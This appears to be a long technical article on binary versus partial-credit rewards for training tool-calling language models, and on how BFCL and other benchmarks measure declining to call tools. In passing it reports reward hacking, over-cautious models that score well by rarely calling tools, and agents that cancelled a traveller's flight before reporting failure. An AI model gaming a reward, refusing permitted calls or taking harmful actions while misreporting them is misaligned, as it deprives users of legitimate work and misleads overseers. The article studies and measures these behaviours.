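With partial credit, the average reward starts at 0 and the partly right output's logit grows eight times as fast as the right one's. As the model shifts towards the partly right output, the average reward climbs towards 0.8. The right output is then only 0.2 better than average and has become rarer, so its logit grows even more slowly. In the simulation, the model stalled on the partly right output for a long time with partial credit, but moved straight to the right output without it.

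This explains the paper's title. If the correct score for the partly right output is 0.8, scoring it as −1 is an error, but the error helps the model reach the best output sooner.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the right output becomes rarer at the start. If its starting probability is $p$, training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ time with partial credit, and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ without it. These exponents are so close that, ignoring constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of less than 2 even when $p$ is one in a thousand. The first bound is only a minimum, so the true delay could be far longer, but the theorem alone does not show that the delay matters in practice.

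The result also depends on the outputs sharing no features. In an appendix, the team considers a right output and a partly right one that do share features, so that making one more likely also raises the other's logit. Partial credit then need not cause a stall. If the two outputs are similar enough, partial credit can even be necessary, because pushing down the partly right output also pushes down the right one. If making one output more likely instead lowers the other's logit, the stall is longer and can be permanent.

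Graded rewards for partly correct tool calls could help or hinder learning. A model that learns to call `get_weather` for Paris but picks the wrong unit has learned most of the right call. If it learns to call `get_water_temperature` instead, it will have to unlearn that choice, even if the arguments are right.

### What happened with two constraints

Shang and colleagues then tested the idea on real language models. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two instructions to each, such as starting the response with a verb. A partial reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, while a binary reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. They trained three small models with GRPO for 1,000 steps and tracked how often the outputs followed each instruction.

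In the main comparison, each model could already meet one constraint much more often than the other:

| Model | Rollouts per prompt | Easier constraint | Harder constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96 | Start with a verb | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 64 | Use at least five pronouns | Start each sentence with the last word of the one before |
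| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | 32 | Use at least five pronouns | Make each sentence exactly five words longer than the one before |

The models learned only the easier constraint with the partial reward, but could learn both with the binary reward. Both rewards tended to work when a model started out about equally likely to meet either constraint. In that test, Qwen3-1.7B had to include exactly 13 numbers and write each word on a new line.

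GRPO also contributes to the stall. When every rollout in a group meets only the easier constraint, they all earn 0.5 and every advantage is zero. The group then provides no learning signal, which is the same problem that partial credit was meant to prevent.

The binary reward was much less reliable than this comparison suggests. On Qwen3-1.7B, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even when the team fixed the random seed, because small differences in the hardware's calculations affected whether the model produced enough early successes. A trainer who can do only one run may be better off with a reward that reliably teaches half the task than with the binary reward.

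The setup also favoured the binary reward in ways that tool-calling studies often do not. If one output in a thousand is fully right, a group of 96 has a 9% chance of containing one, compared with 0.8% for a group of eight. Tool-calling requests vary widely, but every prompt in this setup had the same two constraints, so a success on one taught the model something useful for all the others.

In two further tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the partial reward did not cause a stall, even though one constraint in each test started out much easier than the other. The first test required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list, and the model learned both constraints with either reward. The second required the response to start with a verb and to count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. Here the model learned both constraints with the partial reward but not with the binary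 reward, because it almost never met both at the start of training, which left the binary reward almost nothing to reinforce.

Starting with a verb was also the easier constraint in the test where Qwen3-1.7B stalled. Partial credit for this behaviour held back learning in one task but did no harm in another, depending on what else the model had to learn. The gap in starting success rates is therefore a warning sign, but it is not enough to predict which reward will work better.

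A trainer can also start with partial credit and switch to a binary reward later. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which this worked better than using a binary reward throughout, for models that almost never produced a fully correct output at the start. Partial credit makes full successes common enough to learn from, and the switch to a binary reward then removes the reward for partly correct outputs.

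### Which reward suits which starting model?

The choice depends on how often the starting model already succeeds, and on whether partial success leads to full success:

| Fully right outputs at the start | Does partial success lead to full success? | Reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Either way | Binary is usually enough |
| Rare, but present in some groups | No | Binary, though some runs may fail |
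| Rare, but present in some groups | Yes | Either could work, and partial credit gives more signal |
| Almost never | Yes | Partial credit first, then binary |
| Almost never | No | Neither; the model needs examples or easier requests first |

A trainer can check the first condition with little compute by sampling from the model before training. The second is harder to check beforehand, and may become clear only when the partial reward keeps rising but the share of fully correct calls does not.

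A tool-calling model can start at both ends of this range. In tests by Liu, Qian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B got 88.5% of the Berkeley leaderboard's synthetic single-turn requests right before any further training, but only 22.7% of its multi-turn requests. Under a binary reward, the model would earn the reward often on the single-turn requests and far less often on the multi-turn ones. The better reward could therefore differ from request to request, even within one benchmark. Shang and colleagues suggest studying rewards that adapt to the request and the stage of training.

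## How is declining to call measured?

Most published figures on declining come from BFCL, which *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes as the de facto standard for testing tool calls. Its main measure of declining is irrelevance detection, and a model can raise that score just by calling less often. Judging whether a higher score is an improvement also requires knowing how often the model skips calls it should make, which BFCL barely measures.

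### What BFCL counts as a correct rejection

One irrelevance item asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5. The only available tool calculates body mass index from weight and height, so the model should not call it. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard* (2024), the Berkeley project's description of its benchmark dataset, accepts any reply without a call, whether it is an explanation that the tool is unsuitable or an empty list, and the scoring does not check whether the model gets the area right.

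When a tool does fit, the scoring program accepts any call that matches a list of right answers. For example, in a comparable item about a triangle, where the right tool is available, the model may include or omit the optional unit.

The benchmark has grown in stages. Gorilla added "live" requests from companies and open-source users in August 2024 (V2), multi-turn conversations that September (V3), and web search and memory tasks in July 2025 (V4). EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation of a framework that runs the benchmark, gives these item counts for V3:

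| Group | What the model should do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live calls | Make the right call or calls | 1,150 |
| Non-live irrelevance | Make no call | 240 |
| Live calls | Make the right call or calls | 1,351 |
| Live irrelevance | Make no call | 882 |
| Live relevance | Make some relevant call | 18 |
| Multi-turn | Complete a conversation that needs calls | 800 |

Declining also matters in half of the multi-turn conversations, where a tool or a necessary detail is missing at some point. The model has to notice what is missing, and then make the right calls once the user supplies it.

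Relevance detection is the only score aimed directly at skipped calls. Its items are requests that a tool fits but that have too many acceptable calls to list, so the program does not check the arguments. (The first version of BFCL used the name "function relevance detection" for what is now irrelevance detection, which can confuse readers of older papers.)

Eighteen items are too few to reliably reveal occasional skipped calls. Each item is worth 5.6 percentage points, and a model that skips one call in twenty has about a 40% chance of a perfect score (0.95¹⁸). A model that calls on 17 of the 18 scores 94%, but its true call rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

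The relevance category has also shrunk, from 41 items in the original dataset description to 18 in V3 and 16 in V4. Between the first two counts, the live set stayed at 2,251 items, while irrelevance grew by 7 items and one of the call categories grew by 16. Those gains equal the 23 items that relevance lost, so the maintainers probably reclassified them, which would mean that even they changed their minds about whether some requests needed a call.

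Researchers could get a much better measure from runs they have already done. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the software's documentation, explains that each run saves the model's replies. Anyone with those files could count how often the model made no call on the 2,501 single-turn requests that need one. If the true rate were 5%, the measured rate would usually be within one percentage point of it.

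### Which averages include rejections?

The weight of the irrelevance items depends on the version. In V2, the overall score for live requests weighted each category by its number of items, so irrelevance, with 875 of the 2,251 items, made up 39% of the score. In *How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, a maintainer posting as HuanzhiMao questioned this weighting because the team had chosen the number of irrelevance items itself, so that number did not reflect how often such requests occur in practice.

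The post also describes a flaw in the irrelevance score. If a weak model doesn't follow the required format, the program can't find a call in its output and treats the reply as a rejection. Such a model can score almost 100% on irrelevance detection without ever declining to call.

V4 separates the rejections from the calls. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* gives this formula:

$$\text{Overall} = 0.4 \cdot \text{agentic} + 0.3 \cdot \text{multi-turn} + 0.1 \cdot \text{live} + 0.1 \cdot \text{non-live} + 0.1 \cdot \text{hallucination}$$

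"Agentic" covers web search and memory, and "hallucination" covers the two irrelevance categories. The live and non-live scores now include only requests that need a call, and relevance detection does not count. A 30-point gain in irrelevance detection therefore adds 3 points to the V4 overall score, whereas it added about 12 points to the V2 live score.

For V3, Gorilla's software documentation lists overall, non-live, live and multi-turn columns but does not give their weights. If V3 kept the V2 rule for live requests and averaged the three groups equally, live irrelevance alone would make up about 13% of the overall score. According to the documentation, any category a researcher leaves out counts as zero in these columns, so overall scores from partial and full runs are not comparable.

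The choice of weights can change which model ranks first. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) recalculates the scores of two models on 3,399 BFCL items. Claude Haiku 4.5 leads GPT-4.1-mini by 81.1% to 79.7% when every item has equal weight, but trails by 76.9% to 77.6% when each of ten categories has equal weight. The paper treats this result as exploratory because the full score covers 3,981 items.

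An overall score can also barely change while its component scores change a lot. Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking to decide when to call tools. Its overall V4 score rose from 38.6% to 39.0%, but its non-live score rose from 38.0% to 80.6% and its multi-turn score fell from 52.0% to 22.8%. Its irrelevance detection score rose by only 3 points.

### A model that never calls

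Suppose a test has 100 requests that need a tool call and 100 that don't. One model always declines, one always calls, and a third usually makes the right choice. When a request needs a call and a model makes one, the call is correct 80% of the time.

| Model | Right calls | Wrong calls | Skipped calls | Correct rejections | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
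| Always calls | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Good | 76 | 19 | 5 | 90 | 83% |

With 100 requests of each kind, the number of right calls equals the call accuracy in percent, and the number of correct rejections equals the irrelevance detection score. The model that never calls a tool scores higher on the unweighted average of the two scores than the model that always calls one. It would also get a perfect score on a test made up only of requests that no tool fits, such as SimpleToolHalluBench.

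Some real models score close to this baseline. Qian and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B, before any tool training, scored 82.49% on irrelevance detection but only 16.00% on BFCL's syntax-checked call tests. The plain average of the two is 49.2%, slightly worse than always declining.

This does not mean that the model was good at spotting unsuitable tools. It failed 84% of the call tests, and those failures could be wrong calls, skipped calls or output the program could not read. Still, the model may have had some ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. If it had called equally often on both, it would have called on about 17.5% of each, and more than nine in ten of those calls would have had to be right to pass 16% of the call tests. That seems unlikely for such a small model.

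Training such a model to use the correct format can lower its irrelevance score, because the program can then read its calls and count the needless ones as errors. If the score falls early in training, the model may have learned to write readable calls without getting worse at judging when to call.

### Better judgement, or fewer calls?

Irrelevance detection can rise because the model has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which is called discrimination. It can also rise because the model now needs a stronger reason before it calls anything, which is a change of threshold. Here is a model that over-calls, followed by two ways it might change:

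| Model | Right calls | Wrong calls | Skipped calls | Correct rejections | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 19 | 5 | 50 | 63% |
| Higher threshold | 64 | 16 | 20 | 79 | 71.5% |
| Better discrimination | 76 | 19 | 5 | 67 | 71.5% |

Both changes raise the average by 8.5 points, but with the higher threshold the model skips four times as many calls. The example assumes that the newly skipped calls would have been right as often as the rest. In practice, a cautious model may mostly skip calls it would have got wrong, so its call accuracy would fall less.

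Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a measure that separates the two effects:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of requests needing a call on which the model makes any call, right or wrong. $F$ is the share of the other requests on which it calls. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Before training, $H$ is 0.95 and $F$ is 0.50, so $d'$ is 1.6. It stays at 1.6 with the higher threshold and rises to 2.1 with better discrimination. A model that calls equally often on both kinds of request has a $d'$ of 0, however often it calls. The measure assumes that the model's inclination to call follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of request.

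A threshold change can still be a large improvement if the old threshold was badly placed. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a menu of answers instead of writing text. Each menu had three numbers and a "None" option. On simple sums, Jev picked the right number 99% of the time when it was on the menu, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when the right number was missing. For example, it chose 639 for 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641.

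Jev usually gave "None" a higher probability when the answer was missing, but not high enough to be chosen over the three numbers. The team left the model unchanged and instead chose "None" whenever its probability passed a threshold, which they set using separate problems. Correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, while accuracy when the answer was present fell from 99% to 97%.

In another version of the test, Jev judged each candidate separately as true or false. It got all three judgements right on only 88 of 200 menus, but its AUC (area under the curve) was 98.5%, meaning that a randomly chosen correct candidate would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one 98.5% of the time. AUC measures discrimination independently of the threshold, and 50% is no better than chance.

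Jev is not a tool-calling language model, and Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that reasons before answering, rejected every arithmetic menu that lacked the answer. But the result shows that a 72-point gain in rejection can come from a change in threshold alone. A study that claims that a new reward taught a model when to decline should rule out this explanation. One way is to sample several replies to each request, use the share containing a call as the model's score for that request, and calculate the AUC before and after training.

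### Tests that penalise both mistakes

When2Call, the benchmark by Ross and colleagues, tests whether a model picks the right one of its four options: call, ask, admit defeat or answer. BFCL would accept an invented answer when no tool fits, but When2Call treats it as a mistake. Alongside accuracy, Zhou and colleagues report how often models make unsupported calls ("tool hallucination") and how often they answer directly when they should not. All figures are percentages:

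| Model | Accuracy | Tool hallucination | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.5 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.6 | 59.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 35.1 | 94.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 45.2 | 14.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking after GRPO | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 |

The 30B model gave almost no false direct answers, but it called tools in nearly every situation that did not support a call. The 8B model had the opposite problem. GRPO training on When2Call's training data cut the 4B model's tool hallucinations by 36 points but raised its false direct answers by nearly 8. Part of that improvement seems to come from calling tools less often, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

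*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer tasks in simulated environments, such as a travel-booking system. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a task on which the agent should act and a version of it with one detail of the instructions, tools or environment changed, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always refuses or always acts gets 0%. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $q$ gets both versions right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%.

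The team also reports how often an agent correctly abstains in pairs where it handled the other version correctly. This separates restraint from general ability, but used alone it favours cautious agents. An agent that acted in a randomly chosen tenth of cases would score about 90% on this measure but only 9% on paired accuracy.

Only one of the benchmark's eight scenarios, a lack of suitable tools, closely resembles BFCL's irrelevance test. Others include a missing detail, conflicting instructions and a tool that fails partway through. In 37% of the pairs, the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools.

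Scoring combines a language model's judgement of the final reply with a check of the actions taken. If the task asks the agent to change something, such as a booking, the response must pass both. This catches agents that decline only after causing harm, such as those that cancelled a traveller's flight, found no suitable replacement, and then reported that they could not complete the request.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, with 59.5% paired accuracy, and 13 models scored below 50%. A model's ability to abstain was largely independent of its ability to complete tasks. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. Language models wrote the tasks, but three human annotators each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed.

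### What a study needs to report

A reader can interpret a gain only if the study gives these figures for the model both before and after training:

- Call accuracy on requests that need a call, with separate counts of wrong calls, skipped calls and unreadable output.
- Irrelevance detection, with a separate count of unreadable output.
- The number of items behind each score, and how much the scores vary between training runs.
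- The benchmark version, and the weight of each category in any average.

If skipped calls and over-calling both fall, the model has become better at telling which requests need a call. If one falls and the other rises, its threshold for calling has moved, and $d'$ or the AUC can show whether its ability to tell the requests apart has also changed.

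## Which reward did better in the direct comparisons?

The two best-known comparisons, both from 2025, reached opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that a binary reward beat two rewards with partial credit, by 1.1 and 2.2 percentage points. Qian and colleagues compared four rewards on three models. The reward with the most partial credit did best on all three, beating the strictest by 1.6 to 9.5 points.

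These results conflict less than they appear to. The two teams gave partial credit for different things, so neither tested the reward that did better in the other's comparison. Much of the largest gap came from rejections, which only Qian and colleagues measured. Neither team reports training a model more than once with the same reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Tool-N1: a small lead for the binary reward

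Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four different rewards and tested the results on the BFCL categories that need a call. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Reward | Non-live | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| 0.2 for correct reasoning format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| 0.2 for format and 0.2 for the function name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |
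| Binary, with no reasoning format required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |

The version of the paper that appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 keeps these figures.

Giving credit for format alone lowered accuracy on live requests by 0.7 points compared with the binary reward, a difference of 10 requests out of 1,351, which is too few to mean much. When the reward also gave credit for the function name, the model got about 51 fewer live requests right than with the binary reward. On non-live requests, however, adding the function-name credit worked slightly better than giving credit for format alone.

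The worst reward in the table is also binary. It used the same strict check on the call but did not require the model to write out its reasoning in the set format, which lowered the score by 2.9 points. Removing ToolACE, one of the two training datasets, lowered it by 2.8 points. Both changes affected the score more than either kind of partial credit did.

All four rewards improved on the untrained model, which scored 76.95, by between 5 and 8 points. (The paper's comparison of training data lists the untrained model at only 67.54, so small differences between its figures deserve some caution.)

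Zhang and colleagues attribute the binary reward's lead to less reward hacking, but they did not measure this. The paper reports neither of two checks that would test the explanation: whether partial credit led to more replies with the right format and function name but wrong arguments, and whether the reward kept rising while the share of fully correct calls stalled.

The model's capability is also a reason to expect only a small effect. Suppose the model gets 75% of its attempts at a request right and another 20% partly right. By the formula given earlier, GRPO reinforces the partly right calls only if their reward is above 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94. The softened rewards gave them at most 0.4. Partial credit could therefore change the direction of training only on requests that the model usually got wrong.

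### ToolRL: a larger lead for the graded reward

Qian and colleagues compared the four versions of their reward described earlier. These range from the original, which gives the most partial credit, to the "coarse" version, which gives no credit for a partly right call.

"Calls" below means accuracy on BFCL's non-live, syntax-checked requests, and "rejections" means irrelevance detection. All figures are percentages:

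| Model | Reward | Overall | Calls | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None (untrained) | 19.41 | 16.00 | 82.49 |
| | Original | 46.20 | 77.96 | 56.44 |
| | "Finegrained" | 40.71 | 78.00 | 24.84 |
| | "Intermediate" | 37.65 | 77.94 | 12.45 |
| | "Coarse" | 36.72 | 76.44 | 12.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (untrained) | 33.04 | 42.52 | 56.01 |
| | Original | 52.98 | 81.58 | 84.85 |
| | "Finegrained" | 52.06 | 81.65 | 78.14 |
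| | "Intermediate" | 51.36 | 81.15 | 75.74 |
| | "Coarse" | 51.40 | 79.48 | 77.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (untrained) | 22.09 | 17.44 | 66.07 |
| | Original | 44.10 | 74.38 | 62.23 |
| | "Finegrained" | 39.82 | 64.71 | 56.68 |
| | "Intermediate" | 38.62 | 59.83 | 55.68 |
| | "Coarse" | 35.95 | 52.00 | 61.92 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that a finer reward gives the model more to learn from. The overall scores support this conclusion, but the coarse reward hurt each model in a different way.

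The smallest Qwen model learned to make calls almost equally well with all four rewards. But with the coarse reward it called a tool on 88% of the requests that no tool fitted, compared with 44% under the original reward. These lost rejections explain most of the 9.5-point drop in its overall score. Requests that no tool fits make up 39% of the live set, so a 44-point fall in rejections would lower the live score by about 17 points, and it fell by 19.5. Live requests appear to count for a third of the overall score, so the lost live rejections alone account for nearly 6 of the 9.5 points.

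Llama had the opposite problem. When the coarse reward replaced the original one, its rejections barely changed, but its accuracy on calls fell by 22 points.

Llama's low starting accuracy is not enough to explain its result. The untrained model got 17% of the calls right, so if every request were equally hard, a group of four rollouts would contain no correct call 46% of the time. The resulting lack of training signal might have contributed, but the smallest Qwen model started at 16% and still reached 76% with the coarse reward.

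The choice of reward made little difference for Qwen2.5-3B. With the coarse reward, it scored 2 points lower on calls and 7 points lower on rejections, while its multi-turn score rose from 3.8% to 5.6%.

The biggest change in the table is the drop in the smallest Qwen model's rejections, from 56% with the original reward to 25% with the "finegrained" one. It is also the hardest to explain. For requests that need a call, the two rewards differ only when the model gets some of the tool or parameter names right but not all. For requests that need no call, the "finegrained" formula avoids the original's 0/0 problem, so if anything it should have made the model decline more reliably.

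### How much of this could be luck?

Qian and colleagues also tested how much correctness should count relative to format. They kept the partial credit the same and changed only the sizes of the two parts of the reward. Under GRPO, the effect depends on the ratio of the correctness range to the format range, which is 6 to 1 in the original reward.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the ratios worked out from the published ranges:

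| Version | Ratio of correctness to format | Calls | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 throughout | 77.96 | 56.44 |
| Equal maximum | 2 throughout | 78.56 | 16.44 |
| Two stages | 2 for 30 steps, then 12 | 77.96 | 10.61 |
| Gradual change | 1 at the start, rising to 3 | 78.31 | 57.20 |

Giving both parts the same maximum cut rejections by 40 points, almost as much as removing all the partial credit did. But the ratio doesn't predict the results. The gradual version kept its rejections even though its ratio was below 2 for two thirds of training, while the two-stage version lost them with a ratio of 12 for roughly three quarters of training.

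The team's tests of a length reward also produced large swings. This reward favored longer reasoning, up to a target of 512. Under it, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rejection accuracy fell to 4.5% and its call accuracy to 70.6%. When the target doubled gradually over training, the model's call accuracy fell to 53.2% and its rejection accuracy was 25.1%. With the fixed target, Qwen2.5-3B's overall score fell from 53.0% to 48.9%, but Llama's rose slightly, from 44.1% to 45.0%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues, whose models improved without writing longer replies.

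The paper gives results for ten reinforcement learning runs that started from the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, including one that used PPO instead of GRPO. Two runs ended with a rejection score of about 57%, and the other eight ended between 4% and 26%.

This pattern is consistent with training tending to end in one of two states, partly by chance. It doesn't prove this, because every run used a different reward or algorithm. But the benchmark has 1,122 irrelevance items, so the choice of test items can explain only a point or two of the differences between runs. Repeated runs with the same reward would show how much of the rest is due to chance.

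The lack of repeats matters especially for the original reward, because the same run is the baseline in the tests of partial credit, scale and length. If that run scored unusually well by chance, every alternative looks worse than it should.

Chance can strongly affect the results of this kind of training, as it did in the two-constraint experiments by Shang and colleagues. More recent work has begun to account for this. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026), which uses ToolRL's prompts and tests on BFCL, reports averages over several training seeds.

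The other two models' rejection rates varied less across the same ten kinds of run. Qwen2.5-3B's stayed between 69% and 89%, and Llama's stayed between 55% and 64% except in the PPO run, where it fell to 32%.

The Llama results are the paper's best evidence for partial credit. Call accuracy fell each time the reward was made coarser, from 74% with the finest reward to 65%, 60% and finally 52% with the coarsest. Changing only the scale also had a large effect, with call accuracy ranging from 66% to 83%, but 52% is well below that range.

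### Why did the two papers disagree?

The experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Tool-N1 | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| Training examples | About 70,000 after filtering | 4,000 |
| Rollouts per request | 5 | 4 |
| Penalty for moving away from a reference model | Small | None |
| Partial credit for | Format and function name | Tool names, parameter names and values |
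| Strictest reward | Nothing unless all is right | The same for calls, plus a format point |
| Tested rejection | No | Yes |
| Repeated runs | None reported | None reported |

The teams differed most clearly in what they meant by partial credit. Zhang and colleagues never gave partial credit for correct arguments. Qian and colleagues never tested a reward without a separate format point, and their coarse reward is nearly the same as the format-credit version that lost in the Tool-N1 comparison. Both findings could therefore be right, since rewarding format on its own may do slight harm while rewarding correct arguments may help.

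The results also depend on the benchmark category. On non-live, syntax-checked calls, the original ToolRL reward beat the coarse one by 1.5 and 2.1 points on the two Qwen models. In the Tool-N1 comparison, the binary reward beat the two softened ones by 1.4 and 0.7 points on the same kind of request. So for Qwen models making simple calls, the winning reward in each comparison led by only a point or two, and neither lead is secure without repeated runs. The gap on Llama was much larger, at 22 points.

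Model size alone can't explain the disagreement. A larger model succeeds more often at the start, so a binary reward gives it more to learn from, which fits the two papers' results. But in the MATCH runs without a curriculum, Liu and colleagues trained the same 7B model as Zhang and colleagues on ToolRL's data, and ToolRL's reward beat a binary one.

Those runs also partly replicate Qian and colleagues' results. With the ToolRL reward, the 7B model scored 57.7% overall, close to the 58.4% they had reported. The multi-turn scores were further apart, at 11.3% in these runs and 18.1% in theirs.

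The amount of data could explain why the same 7B model did better with a binary reward in one study and a graded reward in another. With 70,000 examples, enough groups may contain both successes and failures for a binary reward to work well. With 4,000, there may be too few such groups, so partial credit may be worth its side effects. Nobody has tested this by changing only the number of examples.

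**Requests that need no call.** Both teams used ToolACE and xLAM, two public collections of synthetic tool-calling examples, but in very different proportions. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) reports that 56% of ToolACE examples contain no call, while every xLAM example contains at least one.

Qian and colleagues took 2,000 of their 4,000 examples from ToolACE. If that sample was typical, about 1,100 of the 2,000 needed no call. The team says irrelevance detection was not an explicit goal of training, but the model probably had plenty of practice at replying without a tool.

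Zhang and colleagues drew most of their data from xLAM. In their full prompt, they instruct the model to point out when no function fits, which contradicts their rule that every reply must contain a tool call. They tested only requests that need a call, so we can't tell from their results whether the binary reward made the model better or worse at declining to call a tool.

**Training settings.** The penalty for moving away from a reference model could limit how much training changes a model's rejections. Qian and colleagues report that leaving it out gave comparable performance, but they don't report how this affected rejections. The difference in group size probably has little effect. For a request that the model gets right 16% of the time, using five rollouts instead of four raises the chance of a mixed group from 50% to 58%.

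In both papers, the reward that did better was the one the team proposed. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the penalty, the number of rollouts and other settings. They probably did so with the binary reward, and if so, those settings may have suited it better than the alternatives.

### EGPO: a binary reward that also pays for declining

*Reasoning through Exploration* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGPO (Entropy-Guided Policy Optimization), which uses a strict binary reward. Unlike Tool-N1's reward, it covers requests that need no call. On those requests, the model earns 1 if its reply follows the reasoning format and the answer doesn't parse as a tool call. As described, the rule would also reward a garbled call, which wouldn't parse either.

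The team tested the effect of adding 0.5 for a correct reasoning format. They trained two models, with eight rollouts per request, and measured their accuracy on BFCL in percent:

| Model | Requests | Strict binary | With format credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single-turn | 84.92 | 84.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | Multi-turn | 56.25 | 53.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Single-turn | 81.94 | 77.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multi-turn | 36.62 | 32.50 |

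The format credit made all four scores worse, as it did in the Tool-N1 comparison. Hao and colleagues suggest that it is redundant for models that can already follow instructions. The harm from format credit is the best-supported finding in favour of strict rewards, because it appeared in two papers and across three models. But the finding doesn't extend to credit for a nearly right call.

These scores also don't show whether the models learned to decline from the reward, because the single-turn score includes only categories that need a call. The closest evidence comes from multi-turn conversations in which a tool is missing at first, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 15.5% to 54.5% after training. But its accuracy on ordinary conversations rose about as much, from 19.0% to 63.5%, so the model may have become better at conversations in general.

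EGPO also changes how GRPO uses the reward. It adds a bonus to the advantage of each rollout:

$$A_i^{\text{new}} = A_i + \min\left(0.4\,E_i,\; \frac{|A_i|}{2}\right)$$

$E_i$ is the average entropy of the model's reasoning, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token. Rollouts with more uncertain reasoning get a larger bonus, which encourages the model to try different approaches. The bonus is at most half the size of the original advantage. With one success in a group of four, the success's advantage could rise from +1.73 to at most +2.60, and each failure's from −0.58 to at most −0.29.

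A failure therefore never gets a positive advantage, whereas it can with partial credit. However, the bonus has no effect on groups where every rollout earns the same reward, because their advantages and the cap on the bonus are both zero. Hao and colleagues report that EGPO beat ordinary GRPO with the same binary reward on both models, for single-turn and multi-turn requests.

### Binary against ToolRL's reward in a very small model

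In *STAR*, Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that neither 2025 paper had. They first trained Qwen3-0.6B to imitate the output probabilities of an 8B model. From that starting point, they compared several rewards for GRPO training, including a binary reward, ToolRL's reward, and their own similarity-based reward.

The similarity reward gives credit for text arguments that partly match, so "Paris, France" would earn some credit where the reference has "Paris". It scores a written reply by how much its wording overlaps with a reference reply, so it can also reward the model for declining to call a tool.

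Besides BFCL, they used ACEBench, another tool-calling benchmark. It expects calls in a Python-like syntax instead of the JSON that the model saw in training, so it also tests whether the model can adapt to a new format. These are the scores, in percent:

| Reward | BFCL V3 overall | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 49.84 | 39.00 |
| Binary | 51.05 | 35.70 |
| ToolRL | 48.59 | 40.50 |
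| Similarity | 51.70 | 53.00 |

The binary reward beat ToolRL's reward on BFCL and lost to it on ACEBench. On each benchmark, the model trained with the lower-scoring reward did worse than it had before GRPO. Ni and colleagues argue that a binary reward generalises badly because it penalises calls that would work but are worded differently from the reference. The ACEBench results are consistent with this, but the BFCL results show that not every kind of partial credit helps.

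The two graded rewards also differed by 12.5 points on ACEBench, far more than the 4.8 points between ToolRL's reward and the binary one. How a trainer awards partial credit can evidently matter more than whether they award it at all. The paper does not report results for calls and rejections separately in this comparison, and it gives a single figure for each reward with no measure of variation between runs.

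In a test on question answering, the choice of reward made almost no difference. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) replaced an exact-match reward for the final answer with partial credit for overlapping words, and a 3B Qwen model's average score rose only from 48.0 to 48.2.

Laskar and colleagues trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B, on three datasets and a mixture of them, using a graded reward that also gives full credit for correctly making no call. Their code includes a switch to a binary reward like Tool-N1's, so they could have run a much larger test of the two rewards, but they published results only for the graded one.

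## Does the answer change when a task takes many steps?

On long tasks, neither kind of reward is consistently better. The most direct comparison covered four rewards on three model sizes. A reward that began graded and ended binary did best on the two smaller models, and a graded reward did best on the largest. A purely binary reward scored within two points of the best reward on two of the three model sizes.

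Complete success is rarer on a long task. A model that gets each call right 90% of the time will complete a task that needs nine right calls only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), or 4% of the time if it gets each call right 70% of the time. These figures are pessimistic because real models can recover from some wrong calls. Still, a binary reward for the whole task leaves more groups in which every rollout fails, which give GRPO no training signal.

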